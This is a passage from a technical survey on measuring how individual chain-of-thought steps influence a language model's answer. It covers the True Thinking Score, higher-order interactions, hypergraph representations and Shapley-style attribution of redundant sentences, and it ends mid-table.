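The True Thinking Score is designed to detect steps that single removals miss. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a step can contribute to an answer. Their example is finding the distance between the centres of the circumscribed and inscribed circles of a triangle with sides 13, 14 and 15. One step finds the two radii, 65/8 and 4, and the next uses Euler's formula to get the distance, √65/8. The answer needs both steps, so their relationship is an "and". If another step finds the same distance from coordinates, either method is enough, and the relationship is an "or". Removing one step at a time detects the first kind of contribution but not the second.

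Zhao and colleagues therefore test each step twice. Let y be the model's final answer, s the step, and C all the steps before it. Let s′ and C′ be versions with altered numbers. The score is

TTS(s) = ½ · ( |P(y | C, s) − P(y | C, s′)| + |P(y | C′, s) − P(y | C′, s′)| ).

To measure each probability, they stop the trace after the step and add "The final result is". The first difference shows how much the step matters when the earlier reasoning is intact, and the second shows how much it matters when that reasoning contains errors. Because everything after the step is removed, later statements of the answer cannot hide the step's effect.

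In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces for AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues highlight the 2.3% as the share of steps that drive the model's answer. But a step that matters in only one of the two contexts has a difference of zero in the other, so it cannot score above 0.5. A score above 0.7 requires a difference of more than 0.4 in both contexts. The 2.3% therefore excludes every pure "and" step and every pure "or" step, the two kinds the score was meant to capture.

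The second context adds information. Zhao and colleagues computed a direction in the model's activations that separates high-scoring steps from steps with a score of zero. They then added it to the activations for a step the model had been ignoring, or subtracted it for a step the model had been following, and recorded how often the answer flipped. On MATH problems, a direction based only on the intact context flipped 10.0% of answers in one test and 41.6% in the other. A direction based on the full score flipped 38.0% and 62.5%. These results support using the score to sort steps on average, but they cannot confirm the label of any particular step.

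#### What the score does with copies

Suppose sentence a states a fact, sentence b repeats it, and the answer is that fact. No copy comes before a, so altering a changes the answer in both contexts, and a can score 1. Zhao and colleagues change the numbers in a sentence instead of deleting it, so the score of b depends on what the model does when the two sentences conflict.

| How the model settles a disagreement | Effect of altering b, a intact | Effect of altering b, a altered | Score of b |
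|---|---|---|---|
| follows the first statement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| follows the latest statement | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| works out which statement is correct | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row is the "or" case that the score is meant to detect. In the first row, b gets zero even though the model might rely on it if a were missing altogether. So a zero for a repeated fact can mean that the model relies more on the earlier version but could still use the later one.

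The score also misses a redundant sentence when the answer depends on another earlier fact. Suppose the answer requires one fact from sentence c and another that both a and b state, in the order c, a, b. With the context intact, b makes no difference because a supplies the same fact. With the context altered, b makes no difference because c is wrong as well. Both differences are zero, although b would be essential if only a were missing. The score leaves out that case because it uses only contexts in which the earlier numbers are all correct or all altered.

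#### Other reasons for a low score

The score measures differences between probabilities, so it can be near zero whether the probabilities are high or low. If the probability of the final answer stays near 1 in all four conditions, the model can probably answer from the question, which Zhao and colleagues leave unchanged. If it stays near 0 in the altered context, the model did not use a correct step that was available to it. Reporting the probabilities alongside the score would distinguish these cases.

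Early steps are at a disadvantage because the model has to answer immediately after the step. In the base-16 trace, sentence 32 produces 419,430, but the model still has to place that number between two powers of two. If it cannot do this without writing more, the probability of the final answer, 19, will be low whether or not sentence 32 is correct. This may partly explain why later steps score higher on average.

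The alterations can also be too small to affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues alter numbers by adding or subtracting 1, 2 or 3. Changing 419,430 this way leaves it between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so it still has 19 binary digits, and sentence 32 could score zero even if the model relied on it completely. They change only the numbers in the context, so any information it expresses in words also remains.

Zhao and colleagues' strongest evidence of unused reasoning comes from steps in which a model appears to check its own work. About 12% of these steps scored below 0.005 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 21% for Nemotron-1.5B. When the researchers altered the reasoning before such checks, the models switched to wrong answers, even where the check still contained enough information to give the right one. The models therefore did not use the correct information in the check, and they could not simply have been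 answering from the question. Removing one step at a time cannot provide this kind of evidence. It remains unclear whether the models would also have ignored the checks if the earlier reasoning had been missing instead of wrong.

### Telling the cases apart

Comparing several tests narrows down what a near-zero score means. The table gives idealised results for a step whose removal changes nothing. These results assume that the model must answer immediately, without writing new reasoning, and that it works out which statement is correct when two disagree. When a step's result is repeated, the table gives the True Thinking Score of the later copy.

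| What the step is | Remove the whole trace | Show only this step | True Thinking Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| filler beside steps that do the work | answer lost | answer lost | 0 |
| repetition of a result that is enough for the answer | answer lost | answer kept | 0.5 |
| repetition of a result that needs a partner | answer lost | answer lost | 0 |
| any step, when the model can answer from the question | answer kept | answer kept | 0 |

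Removing the whole trace takes the least compute of these tests and should come first. If the model no longer gives the same answer, at least one part of the trace matters, and the near-zero scores for single steps cannot mean that all the steps are unnecessary. This test does not show which steps matter, or whether the answer depends on their content or only on the extra tokens. It also requires a working baseline, whose accuracy on a multiple-choice task should not be far below chance.

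Showing the model a single step identifies repetitions that are sufficient by themselves, provided that the researcher subtracts the result the model gets with no steps. This test misses steps that help only in combination with another step, which are common in mathematics. The True Thinking Score misses them too, so neither test can distinguish the third row from filler. To do that, a researcher has to remove or keep several sentences at a time.

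Some reasoning does fall in the last row. On SST-2, DeepSeek-V3.2 was one point less accurate with reasoning than without it, so repeated sentences aren't needed to explain its low necessity there. But a model that does not need its reasoning may still have used it. The question and the trace could each have been enough to produce the answer, or the model could have taken the answer from the trace but been able to get it from the question if the trace were missing. Replacing the trace with an argument for the wrong label would test whether the trace can change the model's answer. If the model switched labels, it would be hard to maintain that it ignores its reasoning, although the switch would not prove that the original trace had determined the original answer.

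## Higher-order interaction: effects that no pairwise matrix can show

A pairwise dependency score relates one source sentence to one target sentence, so it doesn't measure how two sources combine. In the base-16 trace, sentence 29 adds the numbers from sentences 23 and 24. The suppression matrix that Bogdan and colleagues computed for this trace has a separate entry for each source's effect on 29, but none for the effect of suppressing both.

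A researcher could score pairs of sources on each target instead. For a trace of 144 sentences, this would take 487,344 scores rather than 10,296. These scores would detect two copies of a fact, but not three, because one copy survives the removal of any two.

### Two sources

Let v(1) be the support for a target when only source 1 is available, and v(12) the support when both sources are. The interaction between the two sources is

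v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅).

The interaction between two sources is what they add jointly, v(12) − v(∅), minus what each adds alone. It is zero if their joint effect equals the sum of their separate effects.

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) gives an arithmetic example in which one step finds 3x, another finds 2y, and the answer is 3x + 2y. If the answer has support only when both steps are available, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. For two copies of a fact, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) call positive interactions synergistic and negative ones redundant in *ProxySPEX*.

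Whether two source sentences interact can depend on the scale of v. Suppose the target has a probability of 0.1 with neither source, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. If v is the probability, the interaction is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If v is the log probability, the interaction is zero, because each source triples the probability whether or not the other is present.

### Groups of any size

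The Möbius transform extends this definition to larger groups. For a group of sources T, it gives

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|S|) · v(S),

where S runs over all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself, and |T| and |S| are the numbers of sources in each. A subset counts positively if T has an even number of sources more than it, and negatively if the number is odd. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) calls these numbers Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi, and proves that the dividends of all groups add up to the full output, v(N).

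For a single source, the dividend is v(1) − v(∅), and for two sources it is the interaction above. For three it is

v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

The third-order interaction among three sources equals the interaction between sources 1 and 2 when source 3 is present, minus their interaction when source 3 is absent. It measures how much one source changes the way the other two combine.

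The transform is simplest when the target needs every member of a group T. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) describes a function whose output rises by c only if all the members of T are present. The dividend I(T) is then c, and every other dividend is zero. Other rules produce several dividends that partly cancel.

### Five rules for three sources

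The table compares five rules for when the target has support, where v is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Irrelevant sources leave v unchanged. All the rules treat the three sources alike, so one number applies to all single sources and one to all pairs.

| Rule | Remove one | Remove two | Remove all three | Dividend of each single | Dividend of each pair | Dividend of the triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
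| irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| any one is enough (OR) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| all three needed (AND) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| any two are enough (majority) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| an odd number present (parity, or XOR) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | −2 | +4 |

The first column of results contains the leave-one-out scores, which are zero for irrelevant sources, OR and majority. Removing two sources distinguishes majority from the other two, but OR still looks the same as irrelevance until all three sources are removed. AND and parity also have the same leave-one-out scores as each other, but under parity, removing a second source restores the target.

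The leave-one-out scores are zero because a source's score is the sum of the dividends of every group that contains it, and these cancel. Each source belongs to one singleton, two pairs and the triple, so its score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 under OR and 0 + 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 under majority. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the source had no effect or that large effects cancelled out.

Butler and colleagues' names for positive and negative interactions work for pairs but not for larger groups. Three copies of a fact are fully redundant, yet their triple has a dividend of +1. Under majority, even the interaction of a pair depends on the context. Sources 1 and 2 have an interaction of +1 when source 3 is absent, because the target needs both, and −1 when source 3 is present, because either one is then enough. A researcher who reports a single number for two sentences must choose a context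 or average over contexts, as the interaction indices in the next section do.

AND is common in mathematical traces, and sentence 29 of the base-16 trace is a typical case. Majority can arise when a trace contains more facts than it needs. Suppose three sentences each give one angle of a triangle, 50°, 60° and 70°, and a later sentence gives the largest angle as 70°. Any two of the angles determine the third, because all three add to 180°, but no single angle is enough to determine the largest. Each of the three sentences therefore has a leave-one-out score of zero, provided the model can do the subtraction.

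Parity is harder to find in traces. The table concerns which sentences are present, so a step that computes the parity of three bits, each stated in a different sentence, is a case of AND, because the target needs all three sentences. Parity in the table's sense would require something like sentences that each reverse a sign, so that deleting one gives the wrong sign and deleting two gives the right one.

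### Many copies

The row for OR extends to any number of copies. Suppose m sentences state the same fact, any one of them is enough to support the target, and the fact has no other source. If a researcher removes fewer than m sentences, at least one copy remains and still supports the target. An experiment that removes up to r sentences at a time therefore cannot distinguish r + 1 perfect copies from irrelevant text, however many combinations it tests.

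Sentence 60 of the base-16 trace has 60 sentences before it, and six of them already contain its number, 419,430. If those six were perfect copies, a researcher could remove every set of one to five sentences, which takes 5,985,197 runs, and never see how losing the number affects sentence 60, because at least one copy would always remain. Only one of the 50,063,860 sets of six contains all the copies. A researcher can find that set by reading the trace and looking for the number.

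The threshold is less sharp when the model uses copies imperfectly. In the earlier example, where it uses each copy independently with probability 0.9, removing five of six copies lowers support by only 0.1. A group of k copies then has a dividend of size 0.9ᵏ, positive for odd k and negative for even k. The dividend of all six is still −0.53. It would be −0.016 if the model used each copy with probability 0.5, so high-order dividends are larger in size when the model uses repeated facts more reliably.

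Copies are easier to describe when we count from the full trace. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), which studies components inside a model rather than text, applies the Möbius transform to the effects of removing parts instead of the support from keeping them. For three copies, the effect of removal is 1 only when all three are gone, so the triple has a dividend of +1 and every other dividend is zero. Each single source's dividend is now its leave-one-out score. Switching from keeping to removing swaps AND and OR, so three jointly needed sources now have the complicated pattern, with +1 for each single, −1 for each pair and +1 for the triple.

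*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) combines both versions by splitting the output into an AND part and an OR part. It chooses the split that minimizes the total size of the interactions. For three copies, it should choose a single OR interaction of size 1 rather than seven AND terms whose sizes add up to 7. The result is easier to read, but the method chooses it because its total size is smaller, which does not show that the model computed anything like an OR.

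### What a graph leaves out

For each target with n earlier sentences, a pairwise matrix has n entries, while the value function has 2ⁿ values, one for each subset of those sentences. *Learning to Understand* (2024) notes that computing the whole Möbius transform requires a model run for each subset, and proposes searching only for the largest dividends.

Drawing the results as a graph also loses information. Three arrows into a target in an ordinary graph do not show whether the target needs one source, two or all three. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives each arrow a strength and a type, such as repetition. A repetition arrow between two copies might reveal that they are interchangeable, but strengths alone would not.

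A directed hypergraph can distinguish joint support from alternative support because its arrows can start from a set of sentences. Each arrow, or hyperedge, means that the sentences in its set support the target together, and several hyperedges to the same target are alternatives. An AND/OR graph represents the same structure by adding AND nodes, which require all their inputs, and OR nodes, which require only one.

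| Rule | Ordinary graph | Hyperedges into the target |
|---|---|---|
| OR | arrows from 1, 2 and 3 | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| AND | arrows from 1, 2 and 3 | {1, 2, 3} |
| majority | arrows from 1, 2 and 3 | {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} |

Six more rules, such as "source 1 and either of the others", fit the same three arrows, bringing the total to nine. This count assumes that every source matters in some context and that adding a sentence never blocks the target. Under the same assumptions, five arrows fit 6,894 rules. Parity violates the second assumption, so neither type of graph can express it without a way to mark that a sentence blocks the target.

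Sentence 39 of the base-16 trace depends on both powers of two, from sentences 37 and 38, and on any one of the three earlier statements of 419,430, in sentences 32, 33 and 35. A hypergraph would show this as three sets: {32, 37, 38}, {33, 37, 38} and {35, 37, 38}. An AND/OR graph would connect sentences 32, 33 and 35 to an OR node, then connect that node and sentences 37 and 38 to an AND node.

### Hypergraphs of reasoning traces

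Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, build such a structure to check whether each step of a trace has support. A language model judges whether a set of earlier steps implies a later one. The algorithm then works backwards from each step, choosing one of its supporting sets and requiring every member of that set to have support too. The method keeps a set as conjunctive when its premises give stronger support together than separately, and deletes a larger set as redundant when one of its premises already gives strong support alone. This distinction, judged from the text, corresponds to the sign of an interaction.

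On 305 steps from medical traces, the best version of the hypergraph method scored 0.577 on a measure that balances accepting good steps against rejecting bad ones. The best of four commercial models that judged the steps directly scored 0.568. On mathematics problems, the hypergraph method scored lower, with 0.676 against 0.724 for direct judging. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of joint premises, because the two methods differ in other ways too.

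Other methods keep less of the structure. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, give each step one minimal set of premises, which records the premises that are needed together but leaves out alternatives. This affects their efficiency score, the share of the model's dependence that goes to steps on a path to the answer. Suppose sentence b restates a result from sentence a, and the answer follows from either. Their definition allows a or b as the premise of the answer. If b is chosen, both sentences are on the path, because b follows from a. If a is chosen, b is off the path, and the model's dependence on a when it writes b counts as inefficient. The same trace and model can therefore get two different scores.

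For at least one type of link, the *ReasoningFlow* annotation guidelines require annotators who find several statements with the same content to link to the earliest. This keeps the graph small and consistent, but a reader cannot tell from the link that later statements could have served as well.

*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) recovers alternative premise sets by merging traces. Each step has a single premise set within one trace, but the method groups steps with the same meaning across traces, so a conclusion can have different premise sets from different traces. In early preemption, this could reveal the backup derivation that the model would have written if it had not used the first one. It does not show that both derivations were available in any single trace.

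Premise sets describe what the text supports, which can differ from what the model's answer depends on. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) uses an example from ProofWriter, a collection of logic puzzles, in which "Fiona is nice" follows from her being green and red. But the puzzle's other rules lead from green to young, from green and young to smart, and from smart to red. A model that can take those steps without writing them can reach "Fiona is nice" from the sentence that says she is green. Deleting the sentence that says she is red would then have no effect, so the value function would not contain the AND that appears in the text.

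### Measured interaction order

*Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) defines the order of an interaction as the number of inputs in the group. If language models had only low-order interactions, researchers could ignore most of the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs. The available measurements suggest that this is the case, but they cover interactions among words, passages, prompt items or internal features rather than reasoning steps.

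In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) hid parts of the input and measured how probable the model's original output remained. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the parts were sentences. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest third-order interaction was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. Their settings imply about 27,000 runs for an input of that length. They report that most interactions involve fewer than five parts, but they set the search to find groups of up to about five, so it could have missed larger groups.

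The search uses the Fourier transform instead of the Möbius transform because the Möbius transform can amplify small errors. The dividend of six sources combines 64 values of v, so independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each value would give the dividend an error with a standard deviation of 0.4. The Fourier transform averages over all masks (choices of which parts to hide), so errors tend to cancel.

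Butler and colleagues found that about 200 Fourier terms were enough to describe the outputs in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, where the units were words and image patches. They also found a hierarchy among the strongest interactions, in which more than 80% of the groups formed by removing one member were also among the strongest. This makes large groups easier to find, because a search can build them from smaller ones. However, the Fourier transform produces much of this pattern automatically. Three copies of a fact, or three jointly needed facts, score 100% on this measure, and a majority of three scores 80%. Of the rules in the table, only parity scores far lower, at 50%.

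A good fit on random masks is also weak evidence that a model captures the effect of copies. If each sentence is hidden half the time, all six copies of a fact are missing in only one mask out of 64, so the fact produces about a sixteenth of the variance it would if stated once. A model of the outputs that left out the six copies could therefore still fit very well, even if the target depended on them completely.

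*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a few AND and OR interactions are strong and that most high-order ones are negligible. The models include Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and the inputs are financial texts and Wikipedia passages. The paper's theoretical explanation assumes, among other conditions, that networks do not rely on interactions of extremely high order, which is part of what a researcher would want to find out. Short passages like these are also less likely than long traces to state the same fact six times.

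*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) uses features extracted from a model's activations. With 16 features there are 120 pairs and 560 triples. For Gemma-3 4B, a description that included all the pairs ranked unseen combinations of features almost perfectly, scoring 0.980 to 0.993 on six tasks. Replacing the pairs with 120 randomly chosen triples lowered the scores to between 0.960 and 0.985. The comparison favours pairs because it includes all of them but only about a fifth of the triples, so it could easily have missed a few strong triples.

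Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, varied irrelevant details of prompts and found that purely additive descriptions typically explained about three quarters of the variance in the answers. A trace could have the same figure even if every leave-one-out score were zero. For example, if the answer depends on whether a majority of three steps is present, an additive description explains exactly 75% of the variance over random masks. Every leave-one-out score is still zero, because removing one step leaves two of the three.

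Higher-order interaction may also depend on the type of task. In *Chain Of Thought Compression*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of tokens that predict an answer better than any smaller part of the group. Low-order groups dominated in StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, while high-order groups remained informative in GSM8K. These statistics describe the datasets, not any model's outputs, and rare combinations may inflate them. For example, three numbers that occur together in only one problem predict its answer perfectly, even if they have no special role in the solution.

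Results for small systems may not carry over to large ones. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) reports that pairwise models described the activity of about ten retinal neurons well, but failed systematically as researchers recorded larger populations. Similarly, a pairwise model that works for 16 features could fail for 144 sentences. The data needed to check this grows exponentially with the order of the interactions.

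The nearest evidence for reasoning steps comes from Nikankin and colleagues, who deleted single steps or replaced them with repetitions of "Let me think...". These changes rarely mattered, which they attribute to redundancy, so they then tested whole subsequences of steps. Their single-step results are consistent with interactions of order two or higher but cannot identify the order, because deleting one of two redundant copies has the same zero effect as deleting one of six.

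## Shapley values and interaction indices for sentences

Leave-one-out scores copies at zero because it tests each sentence in only one context, the full trace, where another copy remains. Game theory offers a way to average over many contexts. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley asked how a group should divide its earnings when what each member adds depends on who has already joined. In a trace, the members are the sentences and the earnings are the support for the target, v.

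### The Shapley value

Start with no sentences available, add them one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one raises v when it arrives. A sentence's Shapley value is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φ(i) = Σ [ t!(n − t − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T that does not contain i, t is the number of sentences in T, and n is the total number of sentences. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of T come before i. The order matters only for the calculation, and every available sentence keeps its original place in the text.

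The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two sentences that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Dummy: a sentence that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if a researcher adds two value functions together, the Shapley values add up too.

Suppose that m sentences state the same fact and that any one of them is enough for the target. In each order, the first copy raises v from 0 to 1 and the others add nothing. Each copy comes first in 1/m of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/m, the same as its degree of responsibility. The six statements of 419,430 before sentence 60 of the base-16 trace would each get 1/6 instead of almost nothing.

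The shares are less even when the target needs a second fact. In the earlier example, sentence 59 needs sentence 58 and any one of five earlier statements of 419,430. Sentence 58 completes a sufficient set unless it arrives before all five copies, so its value is 5/6. A given copy completes one only if sentence 58 arrives first and that copy second, which happens in 1/6 · 1/5 = 1/30 of the orders. If the trace had stated the number only once, that statement and sentence 58 would each have received 1/2. Repeating the number therefore lowers its total credit from 1/2 to 1/6, although the target needs it just as much. A graph that draws arrows for scores of at least 0.1 would again omit all five copies.

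### The Banzhaf value

The Banzhaf value averages the same contributions but gives every set T equal weight:

β(i) = (1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ].

A copy contributes only when all the others are absent, so each of m copies has a Banzhaf value of 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, which is 1/2 for two copies and 1/32 for six. The six values add up to about 0.19 instead of 1, so the Banzhaf value does not satisfy efficiency.

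The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency but has a property that Grabisch and Roubens (1999) call 2-efficiency in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. If two members merge into one, the merged member's value is the sum of their separate values. This is useful for traces because the division into sentences is a convention. In the example of sentence 59, sentences 32 and 33 each have a Banzhaf value of 1/32, and merging them into one unit gives that unit a value of 1/16. Their separate Shapley values add up to 1/15, but the merged unit's Shapley value is 1/20.

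The Shapley and Banzhaf values are also the coefficients of additive models fitted to v. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that weighting all subsets equally gives the Banzhaf value, while the Shapley value requires an exact fit for the empty and full sets and more weight on very small and very large subsets. The earlier fit for two copies gave equal weight to all four rows of the table, so the coefficient of 0.5 for each copy was a Banzhaf value.

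### The same credit for different structures

If the target needs all m sentences, the last sentence added in each order raises v from 0 to 1. Each sentence comes last in 1/m of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/m, the same as if the sentences were copies. The table gives both values for four of the rules for three sources from the previous section.

| Rule | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
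|---|---|---|---|
| OR: any one is enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| AND: all three needed | 1 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| majority: any two are enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| parity: an odd number present | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley column follows from efficiency, which fixes the total at 1, and symmetry, which divides it equally among sentences that the rule treats alike. The Banzhaf value distinguishes majority and parity from the other rules but, like the Shapley value, gives OR and AND the same result. Leave-one-out separates OR from AND, so reporting only Shapley values credits the copies but loses that distinction. Reporting both scores would preserve it, since a Shapley value well above zero with a leave-one-out score of zero means that the sentence matters in some contexts but is replaceable in the full trace.

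### Interaction indices

To recover more of the structure, a researcher can score the interaction between two sentences. When the sentences in a set T are already available, the interaction of i and j is

Δ(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The indices below average Δ(T) over the contexts T in different ways.

**The Shapley interaction index.** Grabisch and Roubens wanted an index that reduces to the Shapley value for single members. For a pair, it is

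Σ [ t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] · Δ(T),

where T runs over the sets that contain neither i nor j. This gives each context size the same total weight. The index also equals the Shapley value of i when j is always present, minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. That makes the three-source cases easy to work out. Under OR, i gets 0 if j is always present and 1/2 if j is absent, because i then shares the credit with the remaining source, so the index is −1/2. Under AND, i gets 1/2 if j is always present and 0 if j is absent, so the index is +1/2.

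The signs remain informative in larger structures. In the example of sentence 59, the index is −1/20 for any two copies of the earlier number and +1/5 for sentence 58 with any copy. A researcher could infer from the negative sign that the copies replace each other, and from the positive sign that each copy works together with sentence 58. Removing pairs of sentences from the full trace would reveal neither relationship.

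**The Shapley–Taylor index.** The Shapley interaction index does not satisfy efficiency for interactions. Single Shapley values already add up to the whole effect, so any further terms that do not cancel make the total wrong. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, choose a maximum order k and divide the whole effect among groups of up to k members. For k = 2, a single source gets v({i}) − v(∅), its effect when it is alone. A pair gets

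(2/n) · Σ Δ(T) / C(n − 1, t),

where C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. With three sources, the empty context gets a weight of 2/3 and the context containing the remaining source gets 1/3. Under OR, Δ is −1 in the empty context and 0 in the other, so the index is −2/3. Under AND, Δ is 0 in the empty context and +1 in the other, so the index is +1/3. The totals are correct in both cases: three singles of 1 and three pairs of −2/3 add up to 1, as do three singles of 0 and three pairs of +1/3.

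**Faith-Shap**, by Tsai and colleagues, extends the regression behind the Shapley value. It fits v with a model that has a term for every group of up to k members, weights the subsets as the Shapley regression does, and requires the fit to be exact for the empty and full sets. With k = 2 and three sources, each pair's term is −1/2 under OR and +1/2 under AND, and each single source's term is 5/6 under OR and −1/6 under AND. The OR model predicts support of 5/6 with one copy, 7/6 with two and 1 with three, while the true value is 1 in all three cases.

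With more sources, the pair terms differ mainly in how they weight contexts of different sizes. The Shapley interaction index weights all sizes equally, Shapley–Taylor gives more weight to small contexts, and Faith-Shap gives more weight to medium-sized ones. Copies interact only when all the other copies are absent, which is most likely in small contexts. A pair among six copies therefore scores −1/3 under Shapley–Taylor, −1/5 under the Shapley interaction index and −1/7 under Faith-Shap.

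### What stopping at pairs loses

Researchers usually compute interaction indices only up to order two, because 60 sentences have 1,770 pairs but 34,220 triples. The next table shows what this leaves for three sources. In the last row, each source adds 1/3 to the support, whatever else is present.

| Rule | Shapley interaction, pair | Shapley–Taylor, single | Shapley–Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, single | Faith-Shap, pair |
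|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | −1/2 | 1 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |
| AND | +1/2 | 0 | +1/3 | −1/6 | +1/2 |
| majority | 0 | 0 | +1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| parity | 0 | 1 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| separate effects | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

Shapley–Taylor gives the same numbers for AND as for majority, and the same numbers for OR as for parity. Faith-Shap separates both pairs but cannot distinguish majority, parity and separate effects. The Shapley interaction index cannot distinguish those three either, even alongside the Shapley values. Under majority, for instance, a pair's interaction is +1 in one context and −1 in the other, so the average is zero. Adding the order-three term would separate all five rules.

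Dhamdhere and colleagues consider it a flaw that the Shapley interaction index is zero for majority, because a majority vote depends entirely on combinations of voters. They also show that as the number of voters grows, the sum of the index over all groups of voters diverges and alternates in sign, although the effect to be explained is always 1.

Tsai and colleagues give an example in which Shapley–Taylor gets the sign of an interaction wrong. A task needs at least two of eleven people, each person contributes one unit, and each pair loses 0.1 units through friction. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 per person and −0.091 per pair, close to those figures. Shapley–Taylor gives 0 per person and +0.1 per pair, so friction appears as cooperation. This happens because it scores each person by what they achieve alone, which is nothing. Jointly needed steps in mathematical traces also achieve nothing alone,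 so Faith-Shap seems the better choice for such traces, though a pair term of zero does not prove that two sentences do not interact.

### Gao's experiment on numbers

Gao (2023), *shapley value attribution in chain of thought*, is an early application of Shapley values to chains of thought, using models much weaker than today's. Gao first took GSM8K problems that a model had answered correctly, changed one random number in its reasoning by at most 3, discarded everything after that number, and let the model continue. GPT-4 still reached the correct answer 68% of the time, and 65% of the time on problems it could not solve without written reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached the correct answer 33% of the time.

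Gao wanted to know which earlier numbers each later number depended on, and saw that intervening on one number at a time would miss cases in which a model takes the most common of three values in the text. Each of the three has a Shapley value of 1/3.

In the Shapley experiment, the sources were numbers instead of sentences, and Gao masked them by replacing their digits with underscores. The value function was the log probability of the correct later number. One run over a partly masked text gives the log probability of every number in it, so Gao could score all pairs with about 2ⁿ runs instead of n · 2ⁿ. Gao then set negative Shapley values to zero and rescaled the rest so that the values for each target added up to 1.

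On one example text, the influence was more spread out in more capable models. The average entropy of the shares was 0.80 nats for text-davinci-001, 0.97 for text-davinci-002 and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to equal shares among about 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 sources. This is consistent with stronger models making more use of redundant information, but the rescaling could also explain it. If GPT-4 can predict a number without its sources, all the raw values for that number will be small, and rescaling makes small, evenly spread values look as important as large ones. Reporting the unscaled totals would distinguish the two explanations. Gao presents the work as less rigorous than intended and warns that the values need not match the flow of information inside the model.

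### SalaMAnder

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies worked examples in a prompt, not reasoning that the model writes itself. Each example shows a mathematical problem and its solution, and the model must then solve a new problem. The units are the mathematical expressions in the solutions, such as "2+3=5". The rest of each example always stays in place.

To avoid testing every subset, Xin and colleagues sample by coalition size. For each expression and each possible number of other expressions, they sample at most m sets of that size, run the model with and without the expression, and average the differences. They then average over the sizes, which matches the equal weight the Shapley value gives each size. Sampling every size also guarantees that the sample includes the small coalitions in which a copy can make a difference. The algorithm needs at most 2mn² runs and stores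 each result in case the same set comes up again.

They checked the error on one example with eight expressions, where the exact calculation needs only 2⁸ = 256 different runs.

| Sets sampled per size (m) | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 62% |
| 15 | 45% |
| 25 | 12% |
| 35 | 0% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that 25 samples (m = 25) offer a good balance between computation and accuracy. But the samples for different expressions overlap so much that the algorithm would then run practically all 256 subsets of the eight expressions, and even m = 5 would require about 212 on average. The method saves computation only with more units. With 20 expressions and m = 25, it needs at most 20,000 runs instead of about a million. With 143 sentences before a target, the limit rises to about a million runs, and the check on eight expressions does not show how accurate the result would be.

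Xin and colleagues define the value function as the average log probability of the answer's tokens if the answer is correct, and zero if it is wrong. Since a log probability is never positive, this formula gives a wrong answer a value at least as high as a correct one, and an expression that made the answer correct would get a negative contribution. The paper also describes the value in terms of logits, which can be positive, so the code may differ from the formula.

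Their main result concerns what they call CoSP-0, the number of expressions with a positive average Shapley value. They tested whether examples with a higher CoSP-0 led to more correct answers on five mathematical datasets. The table gives average correlations with accuracy over 15 settings per model.

| Model | CoSP-0 | Sum of Shapley values | Number of expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
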